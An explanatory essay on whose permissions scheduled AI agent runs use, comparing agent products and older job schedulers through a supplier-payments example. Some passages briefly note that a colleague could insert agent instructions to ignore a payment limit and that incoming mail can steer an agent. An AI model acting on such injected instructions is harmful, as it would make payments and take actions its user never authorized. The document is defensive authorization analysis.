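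The run should fail if Ana no longer has access. But if it fails silently, she may not find out about the unpaid invoices until a supplier complains.

Disconnecting an app in Gemini may not stop the agent from accessing the user's account. Google warns that Gemini Agent may still use Gmail in its web browser if the user asks it to. The browser keeps cookies from earlier sessions, including those that hold sign-in details. To end access, the user therefore has to cut it off in both the app and the browser. Google doesn't say whether a scheduled run would try the browser if it found the app disconnected.

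A user can also lose access to the agent product itself. On Claude Code's Team and Enterprise plans, an owner can turn off scheduled tasks for everyone, which stops existing tasks from running. Tasks also stop while a subscription is paused, and the user has to turn them back on afterwards. In an Enterprise organisation that uses custom roles, a member can create scheduled tasks only if she has a role that permits them. Anthropic doesn't say whether her existing tasks stop if she loses that role.

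Glean pauses a user's schedule if she loses access to the agent, and she must reactivate it by hand if she regains access. Glean also keeps a list of people who may schedule agents. It says that people without this permission won't see the scheduling option, but doesn't say what happens to schedules they set before losing it.

Ana's move to the sales department might not trigger any of these rules, because she may still have the same account and role in the agent product.

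Redpanda, which sells data infrastructure and a platform for company agents, has a rule that could make the mismatch worse. According to its *Run an Agent on a Schedule*, a scheduled run has the identity of the person who created the trigger but not that person's group memberships. Many companies grant access through groups. If Ana can use a payment tool only because she belongs to a group called "accounts", her scheduled run can't use it. In that case, Redpanda advises granting the tool to her directly.

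This narrows the run's access at first, but the direct grant is a second permission that someone has to remember to remove. When Ana changes departments on Wednesday, an administrator removes her from the accounts group. If nobody also removes the direct grant, Friday's run can still use the payment tool. The administrator might reasonably believe that removing her from the group ended her access.

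A few products avoid the dependence on one employee. NinjaCat offers organisation-wide triggers, which belong to the organisation and keep working after someone leaves. Their runs can access everything the organisation can, so only a user with full access can create one, and the product flags it for review. With such a trigger, the payments would continue after Ana left, but her own limits would no longer apply to them.

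### Who can change what runs under Ana's name

A Redpanda run acts as the trigger's creator, so only the creator can change the trigger's schedule, time zone or prompt, or resume it after a pause. A colleague with permission to edit the trigger can still pause it. These limits are sensible because a colleague who could rewrite the prompt could have the agent use Ana's access for something she never asked for.

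Redpanda acknowledges that this protection has a gap. Anyone who can edit the agent can change its underlying instructions, model or tools, which changes every scheduled run. A colleague can't alter Ana's sentence about invoices under 500 euros, but he could add an agent instruction to treat every invoice as urgent and ignore the limit.

Glean similarly lets the user control her schedule and its inputs, while the builder controls the agent. Many edits to the agent leave existing schedules running, although Glean emails subscribers about changes. If the builder changed the agent on Thursday and Ana didn't read the email, the changed agent would use her access on Friday.

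Archestra's tasks always run under the permissions of the user who created them, and administrators with the right role can "view and manage all tasks across the organization". Archestra doesn't explain whether managing a task includes rewriting its prompt. If it does, an administrator who couldn't open Ana's mailbox himself could change her task so that the agent read it for him. The rule for conversations is clearer. An administrator who wants to follow up on another user's run has to start a new chat, which copies the messages but runs under the administrator's permissions.

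OpenAI applies the same principle to shared tasks. When Ana shares a ChatGPT task, her colleague gets a copy of the title, instructions and schedule, but not her credentials. The copy uses his own account permissions and connected apps, and later changes to her task don't alter it.

Anthropic doesn't let teammates share a cloud task, but anyone who can change the default branch of a repository the task uses may be able to change what it does, even without access to the task itself. Each run makes a fresh copy of its repositories and, outside project threads, can use skills stored in them. For some tasks, a repository can also declare additional tool servers.

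On the desktop, the prompt is in an ordinary file on the user's computer, and an edit takes effect at the next run. A user can also ask Claude to edit a task from any desktop session. Anthropic lets a task change its own prompt through the dedicated tool only if the user started the run by hand and approves each call. This rule covers only the tool, and a program that can write to the file can change the prompt without using it.

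A schedule can also exist without the user asking for it. When a user connects a bank or other financial account to ChatGPT's finance feature, OpenAI may create a task called "Weekly finances update". OpenAI has a help entry for people who wonder where the task came from. Consent and scheduling were months apart in Ana's case, but here they happen in one step, and the user may be aware only of the consent.

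### What stays fixed between runs

Each product saves some parts of a scheduled run, which stay the same until someone edits them, and looks up others at run time. The parts it looks up can change between runs without anyone opening the task.

| Product | Saved with the task | Can change without an edit to the task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, cloud | Prompt, connector list, choice of repositories | Repository contents, network settings, the user's rights in outside services |
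| Claude Code, desktop | Prompt, any permission mode the user chose, "always allow" answers | Local files, the user's general permission rules |
| ChatGPT | Instructions and schedule | App permissions, workspace settings |
| Codex | Prompt and schedule | Organisation policy, probably the default sandbox |
| Glean | Schedule and inputs | The agent's design, the user's access |
| Redpanda | Prompt, schedule, creator's identity | The agent's design, permissions granted to the creator |

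Anthropic's wording suggests that a task's connector list is fixed when the task is created, because a new task includes the connectors the user has "currently" connected. If Ana created a task on Monday and connected a customer database on Tuesday, the task presumably wouldn't include the database, though Anthropic doesn't say so explicitly. But if her existing mail connector gained access to a second shared mailbox on Tuesday, the run could probably use that mailbox, since the task records only that the connector is included.

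Several companies state that current permissions apply. Glean enforces access when the agent runs, based on the identity of the user running it, regardless of who built it. OpenAI writes that workspace settings, role permissions and approval requirements continue to apply to event-triggered tasks. OpenClaw also applies current permissions to its jobs. Google Cloud's *Schedule chat agent executions* is less specific and states that schedules for its chat agents use the user's credentials.

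These statements can cover only what the agent product controls or can detect. Glean can check whether Ana may still open a document in its own system, but a payment service has to check for itself whether she may still pay suppliers. The rule can be unclear even within one product. Glean says background agents can use only the tools administrators have allowed to run without confirmation, but also that changing a default doesn't update existing agents. An administrator who withdraws a tool on Wednesday would have to test whether Friday's run can still use it.

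Current permissions can also be wider than the old ones. Suppose Ana is promoted instead of moved, and on Thursday the payment service raises her limit from 5,000 euros to 20,000. Friday's run would then have the higher limit, although she scheduled it to pay small invoices and hasn't changed it since. None of these companies describes a way to record Monday's limit as a ceiling for later runs.

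## How did earlier job schedulers decide whose authority a job uses?

Computers ran jobs for absent users long before they ran agents, and the Unix scheduler cron has done so since the 1970s. The designers of each scheduler had to decide whose identity a job would use and what the system would check when the job started. Ana's company would have faced the same choices if it had automated her invoices with an ordinary script.

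### Running as the owner

A user of the job scheduler cron writes a file called a crontab, in which each line gives a time and a command. Cron runs the commands under the account of the user who owns the file, according to *crontab(5)*, the Linux manual page for the format. *cron(8)*, the manual page for the program, says that cron looks for crontabs named after accounts on the machine.

Cron can run a job as Ana without her password because it runs as root, the account with full control of a Unix machine, and root can start a program under any local account. Cron has no stored secret to steal or renew, but everyone has to trust the people who can write to its files. Each line of a system-wide crontab names the account to use, so anyone who could edit the file could run a command as root. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, therefore requires root to own these files and allows no other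 account to write to them.

Cron wouldn't check on Friday whether Ana still worked in accounts, but the operating system checks file permissions whenever a program opens a file. If an administrator removed her access to the invoice folder on Wednesday, the job would start on time and then fail to open the folder.

This works well on a single machine. But root on Ana's server has no power over a payment service at another company, so a cron job that makes payments needs a credential for that service, usually stored in a file the job can read.

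Windows handles even local jobs differently. When a user logs on, Windows creates a token (unrelated to OAuth tokens) that records her identity and permissions, and discards it when she logs off. Microsoft's *Why does scheduling a task require a password?* explains that the system has to establish the user's identity and permissions again for a task that runs later. Windows offers two ways to do this.

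Ana can let Task Scheduler store her password on the computer. When a job is due, Task Scheduler logs on as her and has "unconstrained use of the resulting token", according to Microsoft's *Task Security Context*. The job can reach the same network folders she can. If she changes her password on Wednesday, the stored copy is out of date and Friday's job can't log on. Microsoft reduced this inconvenience by applying one password update to every job under the same account, according to its *Task Scheduler and security*.

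Alternatively, she can tick "Do not store password". Windows then checks her password once and discards it. When the job starts, Task Scheduler gets a token for her through an extension called Service-for-User, but the token works only for resources on that computer. The job could read invoices from the local disk but not from a network folder. This option is better for a job that needs only local files, because it stores no password and gives the job less access.

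With either option, a task launches only if the account has the "Logon as Batch" privilege, according to Microsoft's *Security contexts for running tasks*. An administrator who removed this privilege from Ana's account on Wednesday would stop all her background tasks of this kind without having to find them. The privilege determines whether her account may run such tasks at all, so she might keep it after moving to sales.

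Windows also limits who can schedule a task under another account. Under Microsoft's *3.2.5.1.1 Task Registration Security Checks*, even an administrator needs Ana's password to schedule a background task that runs as her, though he needs no password to schedule one under the computer's System account.

### Tickets that start later

Kerberos is a network sign-in system that began at MIT. A user signs in once and gets a ticket-granting ticket from a central server, the Key Distribution Center (KDC). The user's programs then use it to get tickets for particular services. Tickets have a limited life, so they may expire before an overnight job finishes. Stern (1988) wanted to build a batch queue whose jobs could use a protected file service. In *"Postdated" tickets?*, he asked the Kerberos mailing list about a ticket that would become valid ten hours later and expire ten hours after that.

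Neuman (2005), in *The Kerberos Network Authentication Service (V5)*, specifies a postdated ticket for this purpose:

1. When the user submits the job, her program asks the KDC for a ticket with a future start time. The KDC checks that local policy allows the date and issues the ticket with a flag that marks it invalid.
2. The ticket waits with the job. Every service must reject it while it has the flag.
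3. After the start time, the program sends the ticket back to the KDC for validation.
4. The KDC checks that the start time has passed and that the ticket isn't on a "hot-list" of cancelled tickets, then issues a usable one.

If someone steals a ticket while it waits in a queue overnight, and the user reports the theft before the job starts, the Kerberos key distribution center (KDC) will not validate the ticket.

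The KDC runs only a narrow check at fire time. By default, it copies the user's identity and authorization data from the old ticket to the new one, and the protocol doesn't require it to look up the user's record again. If Ana lost her right to pay suppliers on Wednesday and nobody cancelled her ticket, the KDC could still validate it on Friday. The payment service would have to detect the change. It could also check when she originally signed in and refuse the ticket if that was too long ago.

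Postdated tickets suit a single job better than a weekly one, because their dates can't go past the last date to which the user can renew her ticket-granting ticket. If Ana signed in on Monday and could renew for seven days, she could get a ticket for this Friday but not the next. She would have to sign in every week, which is inconvenient, but the payments would also stop soon after she lost interest and no longer signed in.

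For long jobs, Kerberos also has renewable tickets with two expiry dates, one for the current ticket and one for the whole series. A program can keep renewing the current ticket until the series expires. Two decades later, Watson's draft proposes essentially the same rule for refresh tokens.

Many companies can't use postdated tickets. According to Microsoft's *3.1.5.4 Ticket Flag Details*, the version of Kerberos in Windows supports renewable tickets but not postdated ones.

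### Keeping the long-lived credential away from the job

In grid computing, researchers sent jobs to shared machines at many institutions. *A credential renewal service for long-running jobs* (2005) explains that long-lived credentials increased the risk of theft, but that users couldn't easily choose a shorter lifetime because they didn't know how long a job would run. According to EGI's *USG Proxy Renewal with MyProxy*, the grid aborted a job if its credential expired before the job finished, even if the job had spent most of the time in a queue.

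With MyProxy, a user stores a long-term credential on a dedicated server, and the job carries a short-term one. According to NCSA (2003), the US supercomputing centre behind MyProxy, the user also authorizes a job broker, the program that sends out her jobs, to fetch replacements for the short-term credential. By default, the stored credential lasts a week and each one made from it lasts 12 hours, according to GridPP's *Long running jobs using myproxy*. Someone who stole a job's credential from a remote machine could therefore use it for at most 12 hours, unless they could also get it renewed.

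OAuth divides the work between refresh and access tokens in much the same way. MyProxy's operators, however, could tie renewal to the job, and NCSA (2005) proposed disabling renewals when a job finished or when someone suspected theft. Deleting Ana's Friday task, by contrast, leaves her mail connection in place.

In practice, several jobs could share one credential. The renewal program in *ProxyRenewal* (2013) kept a list of jobs for each credential, but it merged several credentials of the same user into one to reduce renewal work. If the user deleted the stored credential to stop one job, her other jobs would presumably lose their renewals too.

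Automating credential renewal could also reintroduce a stored secret. For users who refreshed their credentials by hand, GridPP suggested using cron to run a script every eight hours. The script read a password from a file and used it to get a new short-term credential from MyProxy. The remote job no longer carried a long-lived credential, but anyone who could read the file could request new short-term credentials.

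### A role instead of a person

Amazon EventBridge Scheduler starts jobs on Amazon's cloud under an execution role, an identity that has its own permissions and that no person logs in with. The scheduler takes on the role for each run and gets temporary credentials, so the user doesn't have to store a password or token with the scheduler.

This creates a new risk when someone creates a schedule. Suppose Ana can create schedules but can't pay suppliers, while a role called "payments" can. If she could attach that role to a schedule, she could make payments through it. AWS therefore requires a separate permission, PassRole, to attach a role. The role must also list the scheduler as a service that may use it. Otherwise, AWS refuses to create the schedule, a problem users discuss in *Got error when create new scheduler with EventBridge*.

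The company decides how strict the first of these checks is. A sample policy in AWS's *Using identity-based policies in EventBridge Scheduler* lets someone create one named schedule, but its wildcard lets them pass any role in the account to the scheduler. They could choose the most powerful role that the scheduler is allowed to assume. To restrict Ana, the company would have to replace the wildcard with the name of a particular role.

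When the job runs, it uses the role's current permissions, and Ana's no longer matter. If an administrator lowers the role's payment limit on Wednesday, Friday's job has the lower limit. If Ana moves to sales or leaves the company, the job still runs.

AWS has extended the same approach to related services, including EventBridge's event bus, which passes events between applications. *Amazon EventBridge expands IAM execution role support to all targets* (2025) announces execution roles for every type of target on the bus and recommends them for all targets. A role keeps a job from breaking when an employee leaves, but it also removes an occasion for someone to ask whether the job is still needed.

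### Orphaned jobs

A job that runs as a person can become an orphan, with no valid owner. Vixie (2010) warns in *CRONTAB(1)* that cron doesn't run jobs for users whose accounts have been renamed, even if the renaming happened in a central directory outside the machine. The crontab still has the old name, although the person and her rights may be the same.

Neuman advises against reusing names in Kerberos, because a new user could get access from an old access-control entry that an administrator forgot to delete. A scheduler that identified owners only by name could similarly run a former employee's jobs with the authority of a new employee given the same name.

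GitHub and GitLab both let users schedule automated work on a repository, but they differ in how they handle a user's departure. In GitLab, a scheduled pipeline (a series of automated steps, such as testing and publishing a program) runs with its owner's permissions, according to GitLab's *Scheduled pipelines*. The schedule can become inactive if the owner is blocked or removed from the project.

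An older edition of GitLab's *Scheduled pipelines* warned that if a schedule's owner no longer had the required role, GitLab would not create the pipeline and would show no error message. *Transfer Scheduled Pipeline Ownership to another user*, a GitLab feature request, says that large organisations struggle to find a departing employee's schedules before they break. GitLab later planned, in GitLab's *[FF] ROLLOUT notify_pipeline_schedule_owner_unavailable*, to deactivate such a schedule after a failed run and email the project's maintainers.

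A maintainer can then take ownership, and the pipeline will run with the maintainer's permissions. A colleague must also take ownership before editing the schedule, and one who starts it by hand uses his own permissions. These rules prevent a colleague from editing the schedule while it still runs with Ana's permissions, but they depend on GitLab identifying the right user. In 2024, SecurityWeek reported a GitLab flaw that let attackers run pipeline jobs as someone else.

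GitHub also links a scheduled workflow to a user, called the actor. GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows* explains that removing this user from the organisation doesn't stop the workflow as long as their account is active. The job normally uses a temporary token for the repository, so the actor's personal permissions don't limit what it can do.

GitHub's earlier rule seems to have been stricter. In *Scheduled actions in an enterprise*, a user cited GitHub documentation for a rule that stopped a workflow when the person who last set its schedule left the organisation. The user expected to have nightly jobs across one to two thousand repositories and couldn't see how anyone would re-enable them by hand. The current rule makes sense for routine tests at that scale, but for supplier payments it would be much safer to stop the job and email a manager.

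GitHub finds abandoned jobs another way, by disabling scheduled workflows in public repositories after 60 days without repository activity. A weekly job that only runs tests presumably wouldn't count as activity, so it couldn't keep itself enabled the way Ana's weekly job keeps its own refresh token alive.

The table sorts the systems by whose identity the job uses and what each system checks when the job fires. The last column assumes that nobody edits or deletes the job.

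| System | Whose identity | Check at fire time | If the owner leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| cron | The crontab's owner | An account with that name exists | Stops once the account is gone |
| Windows | The account chosen for the task | The account may run batch jobs; any stored password still works | Stops once the account can't log on |
| Kerberos, postdated ticket | The user | The start time has passed; nobody has cancelled the ticket | May still start |
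| MyProxy | The user | At each renewal, the stored credential is valid and policy allows renewal | May continue until the credential expires |
| EventBridge Scheduler | A separate role | The scheduler may use the role | Continues |
| GitLab | The schedule's owner | The owner still has the required role | Stops |
| GitHub | A repository token, with a user as actor | The actor's account is active | Continues while the account is active |

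All these checks concern an account, a role or a credential. The schedulers leave decisions about individual actions to the operating system or the service that receives the request.

### A fixed program and an agent

That division of work was usually reasonable, because someone had decided in advance what the job would do. If Ana's company wrote a script to pay her invoices, the 500-euro limit would be a line of code. The payment service might accept requests for up to 5,000 euros, but the script wouldn't request more than 500 unless it had a bug. A colleague could read the script and know what kinds of payment it could make months later.

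Let C be the set of actions that a job's credentials allow, and P the set of actions that the program can attempt. The job can then carry out only the actions in both sets:

C ∩ P

For the script, P contains little more than reading invoices and paying up to 500 euros. Even with all of Monday's access, it has no code for opening Ana's other files or writing to her customers. For an agent, P includes almost any request that its tools accept, so C ∩ P is nearly all of C. The same credentials would let Friday's run send mail, read unrelated files and make a 5,000-euro payment. Only the prompt and any controls in the agent product could stop it.

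Scheduled programs can change between runs. GitHub runs a scheduled workflow from the latest version of the repository's default branch, and a line in a crontab can call a script that a colleague later rewrites. But those changes require someone to edit a file, so an administrator can restrict who makes them, as Debian does for system crontabs. An agent, by contrast, can behave differently on Friday because of an email that arrived on Thursday. Ana's mailbox has to accept messages from strangers, and file permissions can't prevent those messages from influencing the model's choices.

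The freedom to choose is also why someone might want an agent for this job. An agent could notice that a supplier had sent the same invoice twice under different numbers, whereas a simple script would pay both.

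## Should permissions be fixed at scheduling or checked again when the run fires?

When Ana schedules the supplier payments on Monday, the product could record the assistant's permissions and use that record unchanged on Friday. This would be a snapshot, and a postdated Kerberos ticket comes close to one. Alternatively, the product could look up the assistant's current permissions on Friday, which is re-evaluation.

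The date isn't the only thing that matters. A snapshot could cover everything Monday's session could do, or only what the invoices require.

### Four rules for Friday's run

Let S be the set of actions that Monday's session could take, T the set that the invoice task needs, and N the set that Ana herself may take when the run starts. A product could follow any of these rules:

| Rule | What the run may do |
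|---|---|
| Session snapshot | S |
| Task snapshot | T |
| Current rights | N |
| Overlap | T ∩ N |

Under the overlap rule, the run may take an action only if the task needs it and Ana may still take it herself.

For payments, each set comes down to a limit. S allows 5,000 euros per payment and T allows 500. N starts at 5,000, because that is Ana's own limit on Monday. If her limit on Friday is L euros, the overlap allows payments of up to

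min(500, L) euros

The next table shows the largest single payment, in euros, that each rule would allow if one thing changed before Friday.

| Change before Friday | Session snapshot | Task snapshot | Current rights | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 500 | 5,000 | 500 |
| Ana's limit falls to 200 | 5,000 | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Ana's limit rises to 20,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 20,000 | 500 |
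| Ana no longer wants the payments | 5,000 | 500 | 5,000 | 500 |
| Someone alters a supplier's bank details | 5,000 | 500 | 5,000 | 500 |

Suppose a supplier sends an invoice for 320 euros and Ana's limit has fallen to 200. Both snapshots would let the assistant pay it, although Ana could no longer pay it by hand. Current rights and the overlap would both block the payment. If her employer had removed her right to pay altogether, current rights and the overlap would allow nothing, while the snapshots would still allow up to 5,000 and 500 euros.

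If Ana's limit has risen to 20,000 euros and the run uses her current rights, the assistant is authorized to pay a forged invoice for 12,000 euros, and only the wording of the prompt would discourage it from doing so.

The overlap rule never allows more than any other rule, so it is also the most likely to leave an invoice unpaid. With Ana's limit at 200 euros, the 320-euro invoice stays unpaid until someone notices it.

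The sets also contain actions other than payments, such as sending mail from Ana's address, which is in S and N but not in T. N can also gain some permissions while losing others, for example if Ana's employer gives her access to a customer database on Wednesday and removes her access to the shared mailbox where the invoices arrive. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) allows for this by treating one set of permissions as narrower than another only if it is no more permissive in any respect. By that definition, neither Monday's permissions nor Friday's are narrower. A product that compared only levels such as "reader" and "editor" could miss the change, but an overlap compares the sets one action at a time.

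In the table, the payment service accepts whatever the rule allows. If the service also looks up Ana's current limit for every request, a session snapshot becomes S ∩ N in practice, and a task snapshot becomes T ∩ N, which is the overlap. So an agent product might need to store only T and leave N to the service. This wouldn't work with a service that relies on what it recorded when Ana connected her account in the spring.

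### What none of the rules can detect

The figures are the same when Ana no longer wants the payments as when nothing has changed, because all four rules rely on records of permissions, and those records don't include her change of mind. Suppose she decides on Thursday that a new colleague should handle the invoices, and she tells the colleague but forgets to tell the assistant. Her rights and the task's permissions don't change.

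The altered bank details cause a similar problem. The supplier's name and the amount are correct, and 320 euros is within every limit, so any of the rules would let the money go to a fraudster.

A more detailed T would help catch altered bank details. If T covered only payments of up to 500 euros to the accounts on Monday's supplier list, both rules that use T would stop a payment to an altered account. But someone would have to think of this restriction in advance, and it would also stop payments to honest suppliers who had changed banks. A permission check doesn't check consent or circumstances, although a careful description of the task can make some circumstances part of the permissions.

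*Nexus* (Nexilume Research, 2026), a paper on a platform that runs agents across cloud servers and users' own devices, describes an experiment in which an agent viewed a web page with option A selected and an Apply button. The experimenters then switched the selection to B. The agent still planned to apply A, but when it pressed the button without a check on which view of the page it was using, the page applied B. The same happened when the agent didn't view the page again after the switch. These two conditions produced the wrong result in all eight attempts over two rounds, although the agent had permission to use the page throughout.

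The platform rejected the action in all four attempts in which the agent's request named an older view and a newer one was on record. That protection requires someone or something to look again, so Ana's assistant would have to compare the bank details on the invoice with a trusted record just before paying.

Shajari's proposal goes further and makes some circumstances part of the authority itself. In his example, a company has tested a trading agent under assumptions about how much prices move. A severe market disruption breaks those assumptions, so the system reduces the agent's trading limit or requires human approval, even though neither the agent nor any policy has changed.

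The agent can change as well. The company behind Ana's assistant might replace its language model on Wednesday, and that would make no difference under any of the four rules. Shajari would treat the replacement as a reason to ask whether the tests that justified the old model's authority still apply. This seems right for payments, though someone has to decide which tests count. He also concedes that writing a requirement into the system doesn't guarantee protection. If the system can't reliably observe whether Ana still wants the payments, a rule that depends on it won't help.

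### The case for a snapshot

A snapshot is predictable, because Ana and her manager can read on Monday what the assistant will be able to do on any Friday for the next year. If the job uses Ana's current rights instead, its permissions depend on later decisions that may have nothing to do with invoices. For example, if Ana gets a 20,000-euro limit while standing in for her manager for two weeks in August, her Friday job gets it too.

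This is a good argument against current rights but a weak one against the overlap. With the overlap, Ana still has a firm limit of 500 euros. She loses only the assurance that the run can always pay that much, which matters only when the run would make a payment she is no longer allowed to make herself.

A snapshot also records what Ana agreed to. If her company questions a payment in November, an auditor would want to know what limit she set when she created the job. A product that looks everything up again for each run might not have this record. But a product can keep the record without treating it as permission, and the overlap requires one anyway to determine T.

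When the Nexus platform accepts a piece of work, it records the currency, the type of charge and the authorized amount, so a later price change can't alter the bill. But if a user sends a follow-up request while the agent is busy, the platform queues it and checks both the user's authority and the price again before starting the work, rather than relying on the permissions the user had when they sent it.

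There is good reason to treat a price differently from a permission. A price is an agreement between a buyer and a seller, and neither should be able to change it alone after the work has begun. Ana's permission to pay suppliers belongs to her employer, who can withdraw it without asking her or the assistant.

A snapshot also keeps working when the policy server, the system that holds current permissions, is down. For Ana's job, this removes only one of several possible points of failure, because the run still has to contact an authorization server for an access token and the payment service to pay anyone. The invoices can usually wait, too, so the product could try again at 10:00 and tell Ana if it still can't reach the policy server by the evening. The argument for a snapshot is stronger for a job that renews a website's security certificate an hour before it expires, because missing the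 renewal during an outage could do more harm than using an outdated permission.

A product that checks again also needs a safe response when the check fails. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) describes a production AI platform whose gateway was supposed to tie each session to one workspace. When that step failed, the gateway fell back to the user's general sign-in, which let the session reach material outside the workspace. Another part of the platform reported success even when the step had failed. Nobody had attacked the system, and the engineers fixed both problems by making the request fail. This evidence comes from a single platform, but a scheduling product could easily make the same mistake. It might use T ∩ N on a normal Friday and fall back to S during an outage, which would give the run its broadest authority when the product had the least information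 for checking it.

### The case for checking again

With re-evaluation, the withdrawal of a right takes effect without anyone having to find the schedule. An administrator in the payment service who removes Ana's right to pay suppliers may not know about her Friday job. If the removal happens on a Wednesday, a job that relies on a snapshot could keep paying suppliers for about fifty more Fridays over the next year. Re-evaluation prevents all of those payments, provided the permission check returns up-to-date information.

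For payments, the risk of acting on a withdrawn permission outweighs any argument for fixing permissions at scheduling. An unpaid invoice usually leads to a reminder or a late fee, and someone can still pay it. But if a run sends money after the company has withdrawn permission, the company may never recover it.

But the check can't show whether Ana's employer withdrew a right because of the payments or the right lapsed for another reason. If the company suspends her account during a long leave, it may still want its suppliers paid. The run should still fail, since Ana can't authorize payments while her account is suspended, and a colleague should take over the job. The company has to find out that the run failed, and many products don't ensure that it does.

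Using current rights alone is also a poor way to get this benefit, because increases to the limit would take effect as well as reductions. With the overlap, reductions still take effect, but the limit can't rise above 500 euros.

### When during the run to check

Suppose Friday's run starts at 09:00 and is due to pay one invoice at 09:05, pay another at 09:20, and send Ana a report at 09:25. At 09:10, an administrator removes Ana's right to pay invoices. Whether the second payment goes through depends on when the system checks her permissions.

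Tallam compares three possible times to check permissions. Checking only when the work begins is simple to build but misses later changes, so both payments would go through. Checking at each access matches Ana's rights at each moment, so it would allow the 09:05 payment and refuse the one at 09:20, but it can stop a job halfway. Checking only at the end, before returning the result, could withhold the report, but both payments would already have gone through.

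Checking permissions at the end of a run helps when the harm would come from showing someone information, such as an agent's summary of files that the user is no longer allowed to read. It doesn't help with payments the agent has already made, and it helps little with mail already sent.

A job that stops halfway isn't always a problem. Ana's invoices are independent, so paying one and leaving the other is acceptable. Stopping would be much worse if the assistant had deleted an old supplier list but not yet uploaded the new one. The system could check before the deletion that Ana may do both steps, then check again at the upload. An administrator could still remove her access between the two steps, so the assistant should upload the new list before deleting the old one.

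The word "begins" is ambiguous for a scheduled run. If the work begins when Ana creates the schedule on Monday, a check at the beginning amounts to a snapshot. If it begins when the run fires at 09:00 on Friday, the check catches Wednesday's change but misses the one at 09:10. Vendors that claim to check permissions when a task starts should therefore specify which moment they mean.

Tallam calls the timing a governance decision and wants systems to offer all three options. He also wants a check at every point where an agent retrieves data. These requirements conflict unless the options can only add checks, because a company that chose to check only at the beginning would skip the checks at retrieval.

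Surapani and colleagues use the term authorization decay for authority that was once valid but becomes stale, excessive or ambiguous as the work goes on. This can happen when the task is complete, the user gives new instructions, a file becomes more sensitive, or misleading material enters the agent's context. Most of these are events rather than gradual changes, despite the word "decay", so a system can respond to them if someone records them.

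An expiry date on the token solves only part of the problem. Ana's refresh token may stay valid for months after she stops needing the payments, or it may expire between two invoices. Surapani and colleagues point out that a call that is valid as the first step of a task may be invalid as the fiftieth. They suggest that systems also track how long the task should last, when the user approved it, when the system last checked the policy, how far the work has progressed and how many actions the agent has taken.

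They also warn against asking for authorization too often, because people get tired of the requests and choose a broad "remember my approval" option. This is a good reason not to ask Ana about every invoice, but a program can look up her current limit without involving her. A company could check her rights before each payment and ask her only once a quarter whether she still wants the job to run.

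### Rights that depend on what happens during use

Computer scientists worked on this problem long before AI agents. Traditionally, a system checks permission before it grants access and doesn't check again during that access. Park and Sandhu (2004), in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, proposed that a system should decide whether a right exists when someone tries to use it, and should be able to withdraw the right during use.

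Their model bases these decisions on three kinds of requirement. Authorizations depend on facts about the user and the thing she wants to use, such as her role or a file's owner. Obligations are things someone has to do, such as agreeing to provide a usage log. Conditions concern the surroundings, such as the time of day or whether the system is under attack. A system can check each kind before use or while use continues. Ana's run could use them like this:

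| Requirement | Before a payment | While the run continues |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | Ana's current limit covers the invoice | Ana still works in accounts |
| Obligation | Ana has opened last Friday's report | The assistant keeps writing to the payment log |
| Condition | It is a working day | The payment service has no security alert |

Ana's permissions don't show whether she still wants the payments. Requiring her to open last Friday's report would partly make up for this. Opening it doesn't prove that she still wants them, but if she loses interest in the job and stops reading the reports, the payments stop too. By contrast, if the run keeps its own refresh token alive, the payments can continue after she has lost interest.

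*Usage Control Specification, Enforcement, and Robustness* (2022), a survey of the field, also covers obligations that apply after use. Under such an obligation, the assistant might have to report each payment to Ana within an hour. The report can't prevent a bad payment, but it gives her a better chance of reversing one.

Park and Sandhu also let a right depend on values that change as someone uses it, such as a prepaid balance or a limit of five uses a day. This would help with the twelve invoices of 490 euros that together exceed Ana's single-payment limit. Suppose she gives the job a budget of 2,000 euros per Friday. If B is what remains of the budget, the run may pay an invoice of p euros only if

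p ≤ min(500, L, B)

After each payment, the system subtracts the amount paid from the remaining budget. The first four invoices use 1,960 euros and leave 40, so the other eight have to wait for Ana.

A snapshot can record the starting budget, but the system still has to read the remaining amount before every payment. The same is true of any limit on a total or a count, so even a company that prefers snapshots needs some checks during the run.

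Park and Sandhu wrote that systems rarely checked whether a right had been revoked while it was in use. An agent works through separate tool calls, so a system can do much of this checking before each call. Continuous checking matters more during a single long action, such as an hour-long export of a customer database.

### A test in which permissions changed during a run

The *Nexus* paper also tests re-evaluation directly. A scripted agent had to read a file on a user's computer, write a new file there and read that file back. The agent started with full access to the folder. The experimenters interrupted the program that carried out commands on the computer, so the agent's first read waited in a queue.

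They then varied only the agent's access to the folder, removing it in six runs and confirming it in six matching runs. They restarted the program in all twelve. The agent's own process still held the information it had received at the start, in effect a snapshot listing full access.

All six runs with confirmed access finished. In the six runs without access, the agent completed the read that was already queued, but the platform stopped it before it could issue the write command, and no new file appeared. The platform applied the current permissions, not the agent's outdated copy. Both groups had the same interruption, so a connection failure can't explain the difference.

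A simpler test in the same paper is closer to Ana's move on Wednesday. The experimenters removed the agent's access before submitting the work, and the computer received no command in any of three attempts. When the agent had permission to read but not to write, it read the file and then failed in all three attempts.

These numbers are small and come from the platform's own developers. That matters less than it would in a test of a model's behaviour, because a correctly built permission check should give the same answer every time. A more important limitation is that the platform could easily look up these permissions in its own records, whereas Ana's right to pay is in another company's system. The protection also covers only certain routes. On this platform, shell commands (text commands to the operating system) run with all the privileges of the user's local account, so an agent that could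 use them might have written the file anyway.

"Checked at each action" can mean checked when a command is created or when it takes effect. In the queued read, the platform checked the agent's authority when it created the command, but the command took effect after the experimenters had removed the access. That may be acceptable for a file the agent was about to read anyway. If the queued command had been a 320-euro payment, the money would have left the account after Ana lost the right to send it.

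In another experiment, the experimenters replaced an Android device's credential while a command was waiting, so the command's credential stopped working. In all six attempts, the command didn't run at first but ran after the device reconnected. These commands were set to expire after two minutes. If a payment could wait indefinitely, Ana might reconnect her account in March and find that the assistant had immediately paid invoices from January, including some that a colleague had already paid by hand. So a product also needs to decide whether an action it refuses or delays should end or wait.

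### Systems that use an overlap

For a queued action, Shajari's design instead has the user or company set a ceiling on the agent's authority. The system works out how much authority the agent should have at the moment, and that amount can fall and recover but can't exceed the ceiling. Each time it changes, the system increases a counter called the authority epoch.

In Shajari's example, the system approves a trading order in epoch 41 and queues it. Before the order goes out, the agent's trading limit falls and the epoch becomes 42. A checkpoint just before the order takes effect compares the two epoch numbers and rejects the order, which then needs a new approval.

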